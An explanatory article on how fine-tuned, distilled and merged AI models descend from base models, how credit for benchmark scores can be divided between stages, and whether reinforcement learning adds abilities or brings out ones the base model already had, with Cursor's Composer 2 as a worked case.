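# Fine-tuned, distilled and merged AI models: where their abilities come from and when they count as new

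## What are derived models, and where could one begin?

A derived model is an AI model that a developer makes from one or more earlier models. The practice is common because training a large model from scratch costs far more than changing an existing one. If a company downloads another developer's model, trains it for a week on medical texts and publishes the result under a new name, it is not obvious whether the result is a new model, or how much of its skill the company may claim credit for.

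A model of this sort consists of its weights, which are often billions of numbers, and an architecture, which is a fixed plan for combining those numbers with an input to compute an output. A language model's output is a prediction of the next piece of text. Pretraining starts with random weights and adjusts them, using a very large and broad collection of data, until the predictions are good. Strictly speaking, a base model is the result of pretraining, but developers also use the term for any model whose weights they start from.

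### How developers make one model from another

Continued pretraining starts from a model's existing weights and trains them further on the same task as the original pretraining. A developer might train a general model on a few billion more words of Japanese or of computer code. The architecture stays the same, but any of the weights may change.

Fine-tuning trains a model's existing weights further for a narrower task or a style of answering. A developer can collect example requests with good answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. With reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Both methods keep the architecture unchanged and usually change the weights only slightly.

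Researchers often measure how close two models are by the cosine between their weights, treated as two long vectors. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for checking ancestry, reports that fine-tuned models sharing a base typically have cosines of 0.99 or more with each other. For *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) pretrained ten small image models separately and fine-tuned each in 24 ways. The fine-tuned models' weights were on average 325 units from their ancestor's, while the ten ancestors' weights were about 2,750 units from one another. But a small change in weights can accompany a large change in what a model is used for. Among the models that passed a 65% accuracy cut-off on the new task (sorting pictures into a hundred classes,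 with a new output layer), those trained with one standard method had moved only about 3 units.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the base model's own weights unchanged. People often publish the adapter alone, but it doesn't work without its base.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, to save memory and run faster. It changes the weights' values only slightly and keeps their number and arrangement the same. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a roughly 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, a widely used open model, with the 16-bit original and found a cosine similarity of 0.998. A comparison with an unrelated model of the same shape gave 0.003.

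Merging combines the weights of several models by arithmetic, with no further training, and in its usual forms it keeps the architecture that the models share. Write *B* for the weights of the base and *W*ᵢ for those of the *i*-th model fine-tuned from it. The difference *W*ᵢ − *B* is that model's task vector. A common recipe adds the task vectors to the base in chosen proportions λᵢ:

*W* = *B* + Σ λᵢ (*W*ᵢ − *B*)

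Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It changes neither the teacher nor the student's architecture. Because the student receives none of the teacher's weights, Bin Adil and Aamir treat distillation as undetectable by any comparison of weights.

### A small invented family

A made-up example helps distinguish these relations. A company pretrains a model called Alder. One developer fine-tunes it on human-written solutions to mathematics problems and gets Alder-Math. Another fine-tunes it on conversations and gets Alder-Chat. A hobbyist merges the two into Alder-Blend. A university group takes Alder's weights and trains them on answers from Birch, a model that an unrelated company offers only over the internet. The group calls its student Alder-Think.

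| Model | Weight parents | Data parent | Step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder | none | none | pretraining from random weights |
| Alder-Math | Alder | none | fine-tuning |
| Alder-Chat | Alder | none | fine-tuning |
| Alder-Blend | Alder-Math, Alder-Chat | none | merging |
| Alder-Think | Alder | Birch | distillation |

A diagram of this lineage has a dot for each model and an arrow from each parent to its child. Arrows run from Alder to Alder-Math, Alder-Chat and Alder-Think, and from both Alder-Math and Alder-Chat to Alder-Blend. The arrow from Birch to Alder-Think is different because it represents a transfer of text, not weights.

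Without Alder-Blend, the weight arrows would form a family tree, with at most one parent for each model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) gives a real example, the tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 and 146 models derived from it over five generations. IBM's model had 18 direct children, five of them fine-tuned and the rest quantized, and only two of the fine-tuned ones had children of their own. Merged models have more than one parent, so including them requires a directed acyclic graph, in which a model can have several parents but no chain of arrows leads back to its start. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) uses this structure for its proposed map of public models.

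Even the number of parents a merge has can depend on the recipe. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in Alder, 0.54 in Alder-Math and 0.48 in Alder-Chat, so its entries in the two task vectors are +0.04 and −0.02. With both proportions at one half, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.51. This is the average of the two fine-tuned weights, so Alder's own weight cancels out and Alder is only a grandparent. With both proportions at 1, the merged weight is 0.52, which equals 0.54 + 0.48 − 0.50. Alder's weight now has a coefficient of −1, which arguably makes Alder a third parent.

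Data parents are harder to count. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) traced four well-documented releases back through public papers, model pages and code. They verified 28 links of descent through weights and 350 through operations on training data, where an earlier model or dataset helped to generate, rewrite or filter the text. The comparison is rough because a model rarely has more than a few weight parents, while any number of models can contribute to its data. A filter that discarded some web pages also counts as much as a teacher that wrote every answer, and the counts include only what developers disclosed.

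One of their chains shows how indirect such a link can be. Meta's Llama 3 rated web pages for educational value, and someone trained a classifier on those ratings. The classifier selected mathematical pages for a dataset, and Hugging Face pretrained its small model SmolLM3 partly on that dataset. SmolLM3's page does not mention Llama. Adhikesaven and colleagues still count this as a direct dependency because the ratings affected what SmolLM3 trained on, so on their definition a model pretrained from random weights can have ancestors.

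### How many there are

Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. Some are unchanged re-uploads of other people's models, so there are fewer distinct models than repositories.

Most models have no recorded parent. Horwitz and colleagues marked more than 60% of their map as unknown, mainly because uploaders do not say what they started from, and found that fewer than 30% of models name a parent. Two later studies found almost the same share. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found a base-model tag on 29.6% of 1.9 million models, and Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, extracted a usable derivation record for about 29% of 2.6 million. Some of the remaining 70% were trained from scratch and have no parent to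 name. How many is unknown, although some tools infer missing parents from the weights.

Training data are recorded even less often. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a declared dataset for only 7.1% of the models it covered, so a data parent like Birch will usually go unrecorded.

Among the models with a record, Wei and colleagues counted 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tuned models, 124,908 quantized copies and 14,455 merges. They had no category for distillation. A count like this would list Alder-Think as a fine-tuned Alder and would not include Birch.

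The results differ when downloads are counted instead of repositories. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators examined 2,875 heavily downloaded models, which together account for about half of all downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and adds training, quantization or merging, but not if it only uses the same architecture or code. By this definition, fine-tuned models drew 21% of the downloads, models with continued pretraining 16%, quantized models 4%, and models derived through two or more rounds 7%. The share of quantized models was rising fast and reached 12% in 2025 by another count in the same paper.

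Counts of a single model family's derivatives can differ by a factor of two. In August 2026, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its Qwen models had more than 300,000 derivatives. That month, Hugging Face reported 151,448 on its own site, a figure quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba may have included other sites or used a looser definition.

### Four places to start

Someone who wants to test, rank or regulate "the system" has at least four candidates for where it begins.

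A derived model could begin with the pretraining run. In that case, Alder and everything made from its weights are versions of one system, and Alder-Math is a later stage of Alder. This is the most stable choice, but it leaves Birch out of the history of Alder-Think.

A derived model could begin with its last substantial training stage. Alder-Math and Alder-Chat would then be two systems, and a quantized copy of either would not be a third. But it is unclear how much training counts as substantial, and the image models above suggest that distance in weights will not settle this. Alder-Blend is also hard to place, because it has no training stage of its own.

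The named release is the easiest to point to, since it is what people download and cite. But one name can refer to more than one set of weights. Adhikesaven and colleagues found this with "Olmo 3 32B", a model from the Allen Institute for AI, when they tried to match names to files. A shared name also doesn't prove that two models share weights. Wei and colleagues note that Hugging Face's records may show no link between Qwen2 and Qwen3.

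The system could instead be the deployed configuration, which includes both the weights and their harness, meaning the software, prompts and tools through which a model runs. The harness can greatly affect what a model achieves. When Adhikesaven and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, their tracing task in a single prompt, it found 275 verified links. It found 1,060 inside their staged pipeline, which split the work into steps and checked each one. Some of that gap may come from doing more work, but the pipeline's users still benefit.

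Which of these to choose depends on the question. Suppose Alder solves 40% of the problems in a mathematics test, Alder-Math solves 55% in the same harness, and Alder-Math solves 70% once it can run code to check its answers. A buyer who wants the best tool should rank deployed configurations and use the 70% score, while one who already has a harness should compare named releases in that harness and use the 55% score.

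To credit progress correctly, a history of Alder-Math has to include both Alder's pretraining and the later fine-tuning. Starting at Alder-Math's release makes its developer seem to have produced a 55% model in a few days, when 40 of those points were there beforehand. Covering only the pretraining would leave out the fine-tuning. That would be a serious omission now, since the second International AI Safety Report, quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), attributes a growing share of improvements to techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

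*Economies of Open Intelligence* uses two starting points. For training methods and data, the annotators recorded only the latest derivation. For some of the market shares, Longpre and colleagues credited each download to the base model and its developer, a rule they call "Recursive Model Attribution". They regard crediting the adapted model as equally valid. The choice can matter a lot, since Horwitz and colleagues found that half of the models with descendants have fewer downloads than their descendants combined.

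Legal duty has to fall on someone who could have acted differently. Alder's company had no say in what the university group did with Birch's answers, and a hobbyist who only quantizes Alder can hardly document its pretraining. This is a reason to start at the last substantial training stage, with a threshold that a developer can check in advance, though European Union law has its own account of a model's lifecycle. Licences can also restrict training on a model's outputs. The Llama 3 licence forbids using its outputs to improve other large language models, except Llama 3 itself and its derivatives. Adhikesaven and colleagues consider it an open question whether this clause covers the page ratings behind SmolLM3, and the question would never arise under a rule based only on weights.

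The deployed configuration seems the natural unit for judging danger, because people can do harm with the 70% system and not just the 40% one. But a tester who looks only at that configuration may miss a fault it shares with related models. If Alder has a hidden bias, Alder-Math, Alder-Chat and Alder-Blend may all have it, and somebody who knows the lineage can check them.

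## How can credit be divided between a base model and later training?

The developer of Alder-Math can claim 15 of its 55 points, because Alder already scored 40 in the same harness. This subtraction compares the model's score with what it would have been without the fine-tuning. Researchers can make the same comparison for any stage in a model's history, including pretraining, but usually nobody has trained a model that skipped that stage.

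### What a stage's effect is

A general definition comes from Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* They treat training as a long series of small updates to a model's weights. A stage *S* is any set of those updates, such as one round of fine-tuning. Write θ for the final weights, θ′ for the weights that the same process would have produced if it had skipped the updates in *S*, and γ(*x*, θ) for how well a model with weights θ does on a test item *x*. Then

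effect of *S* = γ(*x*, θ) − γ(*x*, θ′)

Suppose a developer fine-tunes Alder on mathematics and then on conversations. To find the effect of the mathematics stage, one would run the conversation stage directly on Alder, with the same data and settings, and subtract that model's score from the score of the model trained on both. Comparing scores just before and just after the mathematics stage would give a different answer if the conversation stage erased some of the mathematical ability.

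For the last stage, θ′ is the model that the stage started from. A base model's published weights are therefore the counterfactual for everything done to it after release. For pretraining, θ′ is the model produced by running the later training from random weights, which developers have little reason to do.

Measuring the exact effect of even one piece of training text requires a tightly controlled comparison. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) inserted a passage of 194 tokens (words or parts of words) into one of the 256 rows of text that a model processed at step 200 of 9,536. Each run had a twin without the passage. The two had bit-for-bit identical weights at step 199, and training after that was deterministic, so any later difference came from the passage. The passage's effect had decayed by the end of training, so the result depended on when the researchers measured it.

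Zhang and colleagues accept a looser match when they retrain with a whole stage left out. The next stage then starts with a new learning-rate schedule and no record of earlier updates, as is usual when stages are run as separate training jobs.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Retraining a large model once per stage is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues developed the Accountability Attribution Score (AA-Score), an estimate that uses a detailed log of the original training run.

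The calculation starts with a single update. If training had skipped it, the weights immediately afterwards would have differed by exactly the amount that the update moved them. Call this difference *d*. Later updates depend on the current weights, so they would have been slightly different too, and *d* changes as training goes on. For a model with one weight and the simplest training method, each later update turns the difference into

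*d*ₖ₊₁ = (1 − η(*h* + λ)) *d*ₖ

η is the learning rate, which sets the size of an update. The loss is the error that training is meant to reduce, and *h* is its curvature, or how fast its slope changes as the weight changes. λ is weight decay, which steadily pulls the weight towards zero. In a real model, *d* has an entry for every weight, and a matrix replaces the bracket. The full version also tracks momentum, the part of each update that carries over from earlier ones.

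At the end of training, AA-Score multiplies the remaining difference in the weights by the slope of γ, which is how much performance changes per unit of change in the final weights. This gives the effect of one update, and adding up these effects across a stage gives the effect of the stage. Only the multiplication involves the test item, so a developer can do the computationally heavy part once and reuse the result for any test.

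For example, suppose an update moved the weight by 0.1, and the bracket equals 0.9 for each of ten later updates. The difference shrinks to about 0.035. If performance rises by 2 for each unit of the weight, the estimated effect is about 0.07. With a bracket of 1.1, the difference would instead grow to about 0.26 and the estimated effect would be about 0.52.

The method is approximate because it uses curvatures and slopes from the run that happened. A run that skipped the stage would have had its own, and the more the two runs diverge, the less useful one is for estimating the other.

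In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with no 4s, then inserted a single 4 at training step 30. AA-Score gave that step the largest positive effect on recognising the same 4, and a strong positive effect on other 4s. The effect on a 9, which looks similar, was slightly negative, and the effect on a 2 was close to zero. When they gave five batches of images the wrong labels, the steps that used those batches got negative scores.

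They also retrained models without particular stages and measured how well the results correlated with the estimates across test items. On the digits, the correlation averaged about 0.95. For a language model that learned to detect toxic comments in three stages, it was between 0.86 and 0.98. For a model that classified faces by hair colour, it was 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84 for the first, second and third stages. For chest X-rays, the third stage had the lowest correlation, 0.74, so early stages are not always the hardest to estimate.

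These results are good enough to identify a stage that did harm. In another test, the toxicity model had learned to rely partly on whether a comment mentioned race, gender or religion. Zhang and colleagues divided its training into ten stages and scored how much each contributed to this reliance. Retraining without the three highest-scoring stages reduced the reliance, and retraining without the two stages that had negative scores increased it.

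Dividing a score requires estimates of the right size, which a correlation can't confirm because it would be just as high if every estimate were twice the true effect. The method also needs a performance measure that changes smoothly, such as the one used in the experiments, the log of the probability that a model gives to the right answer. A coding benchmark counts solved tasks, so the method would need a smoother measure in its place.

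Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the error:

error ≤ ½ *L* *D*² exp(2ηΛ*n*)

*D* is the total size of the stage's updates, *n* is the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of training, Λ measures how unstable training is, and *L* combines several properties of the loss and the performance measure. Doubling *D* makes the limit four times as large, and *n* is in the exponent. The limit describes a worst case, but pretraining has the largest *n*, because it comes first, and usually the largest *D*, because it moves the weights furthest. The estimate should be most reliable for a short final stage, but it is least needed there because the base model is already available for comparison. It seems most useful for stages in the middle of a single developer's own training run.

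The largest model in the running-time tests had 410 million weights, and the researchers trained only an adapter of 788,000 weights. They describe using the method on large models as an open question. They also assume access to the full training log, but when one company pretrains a model and another trains it further, each may have only its own part of the log.

### The contribution to a single response

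*TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) measures only how much fine-tuning contributes to a single response. A typical language model passes an internal state through a series of layers, each of which adds something to it. At every layer of the fine-tuned model, the method also runs the matching layer of the base model on the same state. The base layer's addition is the pretraining component. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned layer's addition gives the fine-tuning component.

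The method adds up each component over all layers, at the last token of the prompt. If *P* and *F* are the sizes of the two sums, the Tuning Contribution is

TuCo = *F* / (*P* + *F*)

With *P* = 30 and *F* = 10, TuCo is 0.25. If fine-tuning had changed nothing, it would be 0.

Nuti and colleagues tested nine open models with up to 13 billion weights. Fine-tuning data for assistants look like chats, so TuCo should be higher on chats than on ordinary web text. In eight of the models, a randomly chosen chat had a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen piece of web text at least 89% of the time, and in the ninth it did so 63% of the time. Prompts designed to get around a model's safety training lowered TuCo. The researchers also changed models' behaviour by scaling the fine-tuning component up or down at every layer. When they increased it by 25%, Llama 2 13B agreed 24% more with statements of Christian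 belief.

So the component affects what a model does, but a TuCo of 0.25 doesn't mean that fine-tuning deserves a quarter of the credit for a right answer. A large *F* might change only the tone, while a small one might change the answer from a wrong number to the right one. The pretraining component also differs from what the base model would have done alone, because from the second layer on, the base layers receive a state that fine-tuning has already altered.

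### Composer 2 and its undisclosed base

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 on March 19, 2026, without naming the model it started from. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, an outside developer found the model's identifier within hours by routing the editor's traffic through a program on his own machine. The identifier pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Kimi employees with the discovery.

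The next day Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation and that Cursor had access to it through an authorised commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger conceded, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base". When Cursor later released Composer 2.5, it named the same base in *Introducing Composer 2.5*.

According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor vice president Lee Robinson divided the credit by share of compute, attributing roughly a quarter of the total to the base model and the rest to Cursor's own training. The Decoder reported the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which would be a different claim, since much of Cursor's work was reinforcement learning.

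It is also unclear which earlier training the quarter includes. Kimi K2.5 is itself a derived model, made by continuing to pretrain an earlier model, Kimi-K2-Base, on about 15 trillion tokens, according to NVIDIA's page for it. Suppose Robinson counted only that continued pretraining, and the original pretraining of Kimi-K2-Base used the same amount of compute. The two stages would then each contribute one unit of compute for every three from Cursor, so the base's share would be two fifths instead of a quarter.

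### What Composer 2 gained

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining, mostly on code, followed by reinforcement learning on coding tasks inside a close copy of Cursor's product. The company ran the base model and the finished model in its own harness on three tests. CursorBench is Cursor's internal set of tasks taken from its engineers' work. SWE-bench Multilingual tests whether a model can fix reported problems in public software projects in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench tests how well it works at the command line.

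| Test | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's harness | Composer 2, Cursor's harness | Same-harness gain | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Gain over Moonshot's figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 25.3 | none | none |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 8.6 | 73.0 | 0.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 14.4 | 50.8 | 10.9 |

A same-harness gain is a derived model's score minus its base's score when both run in the same harness. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's model has a same-harness gain of 8.6 points over Kimi K2.5, but it scores only 0.7 points above the result Moonshot published for Kimi K2.5. Anyone comparing the two companies' announcements would therefore conclude that Cursor's training had done almost nothing for this kind of task. Cursor describes the two models' performance on the test as similar.

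A gap of 7.9 points between two runs of the same model is not unusual. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness moved results on SWE-bench Verified, a related test, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks and found differences of up to 8 points, or only four tasks, between harnesses for the same model.

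The same-harness gain removes this source of error but has its own bias. Cursor trained Composer 2 in the harness used for the test, so Composer 2 had been trained with those tools and Kimi K2.5 had not. Part of the 8.6-point gain may come from familiarity with Cursor's tools, which is useful to Cursor's customers but of little use to anyone else. Other outside models also scored lower on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's harness than in their developers' own reports. The Chinese model GLM-5 scored 66.9 against 73.3, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 75.8 against 77.8.

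Composer 2.5 has a similar advantage in its own developer's harness. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an independent index of coding tests in Cursor's harness. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65 in their own developers' harnesses, each at a high effort setting, but both did worse than Composer 2.5 in Cursor's.

A complete comparison would also run Composer 2 in Moonshot's harness. If it scored 70 there, whether Composer 2 or Kimi K2.5 was stronger would depend on the harness, and no single number would describe what Cursor's training had added. The 25.3 points on CursorBench should also be interpreted carefully, because Cursor chose the tasks, the harness and the training to resemble one another.

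### Three ways to share one score

Suppose, all the same, that someone wants to divide Composer 2's 61.3 points on CursorBench between Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's later training.

If credit is divided by compute, later training gets about 75%, or 46 points. This split measures only how much compute was used. If Cursor had used the same amount again on a failed run and counted it, its share would have been larger for the same score. The base's share can also fall when the base hasn't changed. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 went to additional training, which leaves Kimi K2.5 with 15% of the newer model, although Cursor started from the same weights as before. If Cursor counted both models in the same way, its own compute had nearly doubled relative to the base's.

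Measured by the increment over the base, later training accounts for 61.3 − 36.0 = 25.3 points, or 41% of the final score. Zhang and colleagues define the effect of the last stage this way, and both scores come from real runs. The increment doesn't show whether those points reflect new abilities or ones that Kimi K2.5 already had but rarely used. It also gives the base all the credit for the first 36 points simply because the base came first.

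The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of joint work. Each contributor's share is the amount they add to the total on joining, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join, so the method does not favour whoever came first. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes it as the unique fair division rule in cooperative games.

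Two contributors can be counted in two orders. If the base is counted first, it adds 36.0 and later training adds 25.3. If later training is counted first, it adds whatever Cursor's training would have achieved from random weights, and the base adds the rest. The second order is used only to divide credit, since the base was actually trained first, but it requires a score for later training without the base.

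If that score is zero, later training adds 25.3 points when counted after the base and 0 when counted before it, an average of 12.65 points, or 21% of the total. The base adds 36.0 points when counted first and 61.3 when counted second, an average of 48.65.

Cursor's later training included continued pretraining, which would teach even a model with random weights something about code. If Cursor had done only reinforcement learning, zero would be a natural guess for the score of later training alone, because a random model produces gibberish and a grader would have nothing to reward. If later training alone could reach 20 points, its average contribution would be (25.3 + 20)/2 = 22.65 points, or 37% of the total. Each extra point in the assumed score raises that average by half a point.

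| Method | Points for later training | Share of 61.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | 46 | about 75% |
| Increment over the base | 25.3 | 41% |
| Shapley value, if later training alone scores 0 | 12.65 | 21% |
| Shapley value, if later training alone scores 20 | 22.65 | 37% |

The increment seems the right figure for somebody deciding whether Cursor's work was worth paying for, because Kimi K2.5 was available anyway. The Shapley value suits a case where the two developers are splitting a prize and neither has a prior claim to it. In that case, it is awkward that the result depends so heavily on a training run that would be expensive and produce a model nobody wants.

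### Stages that need each other

Running that experiment would supply the missing score, but dividing the credit would still require a choice. In the first case, where later training alone scores zero, skipping later training would lower the score by 25.3 points, and skipping the base model would lower it by all 61.3. These effects add up to 86.6 points, more than the model scored, because 25.3 of the points depend on both stages and are counted twice.

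If later training alone scored 20, the two effects would be 25.3 and 41.3, and only 5.3 points would need both. The Shapley value gives each contributor what it achieves alone plus half of the points that need both. Splitting those points equally is a reasonable convention, which follows from Shapley's condition that contributors who make the same difference in every combination should get the same share. But the scores are also consistent with giving all of those points to either side, and a company that spent three times as much as its partner might well ask for more than half of them.

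The result also depends on how many contributors one counts. Suppose a model scores 60 and would score nothing if any stage were missing. With one base stage and one later stage, each gets 30 points. If the later developer lists continued pretraining and reinforcement learning separately, each of the three contributors gets 20, and that developer's total rises from 30 to 40 even though the training is the same. Moonshot could then list Kimi-K2-Base separately too, which would give each of the four contributors 15 points and bring both companies back to 30.

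More stages also require more runs. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) uses the same rule to measure how the languages in a training set help one another. An exact calculation for *K* languages would require pretraining 2ᴷ − 1 models. For the four stages behind Composer 2, that would be 15 models. *ShapleyLaw* instead uses a single real run and divides the improvement at each step among the languages in that step. This shortcut would not help much with stages, because they run one after another. It would credit each improvement to whichever stage was running at the time, as the increment method does.

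Cursor has direct evidence that the stages in Composer's recipe interact. It gave copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, three different amounts of continued pretraining on code, then put each copy through the same short fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better after continued pretraining also earned higher rewards after reinforcement learning. Part of the benefit of continued pretraining therefore appeared only after reinforcement learning, and a simple comparison of the model before and after that stage would credit it to reinforcement learning.

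Base models, too, can evidently be valuable in ways that their own benchmark scores don't show. When Cursor chose between Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, it ignored their scores on tests of coding agents because it had found them less predictive of the final model's performance. Instead, it compared the models' coding knowledge, how well they kept track of a file through many edits, and how well they predicted Cursor's own code.

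Suppose another base also scored 36.0 on CursorBench but reached only 50 after the same later training. The increment method would credit that training with 14 points on this base and 25.3 on the original, although the whole difference came from the base. Running the same later training on several bases would at least show how much the choice of base matters. Cursor did this on a small scale with its three copies of Qwen.

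## Does later training add abilities or bring out existing ones?

Alder solves 40% of the problems in a test and Alder-Math solves 55%, but these scores don't show where the extra 15 points came from. Fine-tuning may have made the model reliable on problems that Alder could already solve occasionally, or it may have enabled Alder-Math to solve problems that Alder would almost never have got right. Most of the dispute concerns reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong.

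If the first explanation is correct, the ability came from the base model and later training made it reliable. That reliability can still be very useful, because most users ask once and can't check the answer. If the second is correct, later training supplied the ability as well.

The line between adding abilities and bringing out existing ones is not sharp. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however tiny. In the strictest sense, then, a base model can already write any proof, so it is more useful to ask whether it would do so within a realistic number of attempts.

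### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 2%. The chance that 256 attempts all fail is 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.6%, so its pass@256 is about 99%.

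Suppose training raises the success rate on this problem from 2% to 60%. Pass@1 increases thirtyfold, but pass@256 hardly changes, because the base model would nearly always have found a solution in 256 attempts. If the base model's success rate had been one in a million, its pass@256 would have been 0.03%, and training it to the same 60% would have raised pass@256 to almost 100%. Comparing a base model with its descendant at a large *k* can therefore distinguish a problem the base model sometimes solved from one it almost never solved, even though the two cases look much the same at *k* = 1.

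A test score is an average over problems, so the two models' curves can also cross. For example, on a test of ten problems, the base might have a 2% chance of solving each one, while its descendant has a 90% chance on six and no chance on the other four. With one attempt per problem, the descendant scores 54% and the base 2%, but with 256 attempts the base scores 99% and the descendant 60%.

Very large values of *k* reward guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1%, a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@8192 of more than 99%.

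### Evidence that the base sets the limit

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. Its mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 8B, on six tests ranging from school word problems to the 2024 AIME. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, with no worked examples.

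The trained models did better with one attempt. As the number of attempts, *k*, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every test. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-weight base model was ahead by about 9% at *k* = 128. Two other trained models, chosen because they did well on the AIME, started nearly 30% ahead of their base models, which still overtook them.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, the set of school word problems. The base model had answered 25 of them correctly, with at least one valid solution for 24. The trained model had also answered 25 correctly, with at least one valid solution for 23. The pattern was the same for programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by chance.

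In the researchers' own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell. The model became more reliable on average but stopped solving some problems it had occasionally solved before. With all six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. By this measure, reinforcement learning did not come close to making the model reliably solve every problem the base model could sometimes solve.

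Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the base model already contained all of the trained models' lines of reasoning. They have less evidence for this, because they checked the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers on only two AIME problems.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a more direct test on a small scale. A small Qwen model got 29 GSM8K problems wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When the model from before this training was given 64 attempts at each problem, it solved all 29. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%, which is too high for guesswork, so its original wrong answers were poor evidence that it couldn't solve the problems.

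The training method helps explain why the base model matters so much. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more probable. If every answer in the group fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight answers per group, a 2% success rate gives a 15% chance of at least one success, while a 0.01% success rate gives less than a 0.1% chance. The model can learn a problem that hard only if practice on easier ones first raises its success rate.

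### Longer training and Composer 2

One reply is that the training runs were too short. NVIDIA researchers tested this with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025). According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, ProRL showed that more training steps could expand what a model can solve, but after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance sometimes got worse.

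NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-weight model in this series on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, which took about 16,000 GPU-hours. A penalty discouraged the model from moving far from a reference copy of itself. When progress stalled, the researchers replaced the reference with a recent copy, which let the model move further. Compared with the starting model, pass@1 rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% in logic puzzles. These gains are large, but they are all for single attempts, so they are compatible with both explanations.

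Wu, Xuan and colleagues retested two ProRL models with up to 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. They counted a question as solved if a model got it right at least once. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model did. Both models solved another 2,388. Even if training had changed nothing, chance would produce some gains and losses because rare successes vary between runs, but it should produce about as many gains as losses.

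The results varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first ProRL model succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt and the starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, the ProRL model scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model was ahead, 40% to 30%. On three other puzzles, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts plotted, which is some evidence that its training added abilities.

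Guessing may account for part of the losses. On the 2024 AIME, the starting model reached 93.3% with 8,192 attempts and the first ProRL model reached 83.3%, a difference of three problems out of thirty. Wu, Xuan and colleagues also found that some trained models give fewer different final answers. Such models have fewer chances to be right by accident, which could matter with this many attempts.

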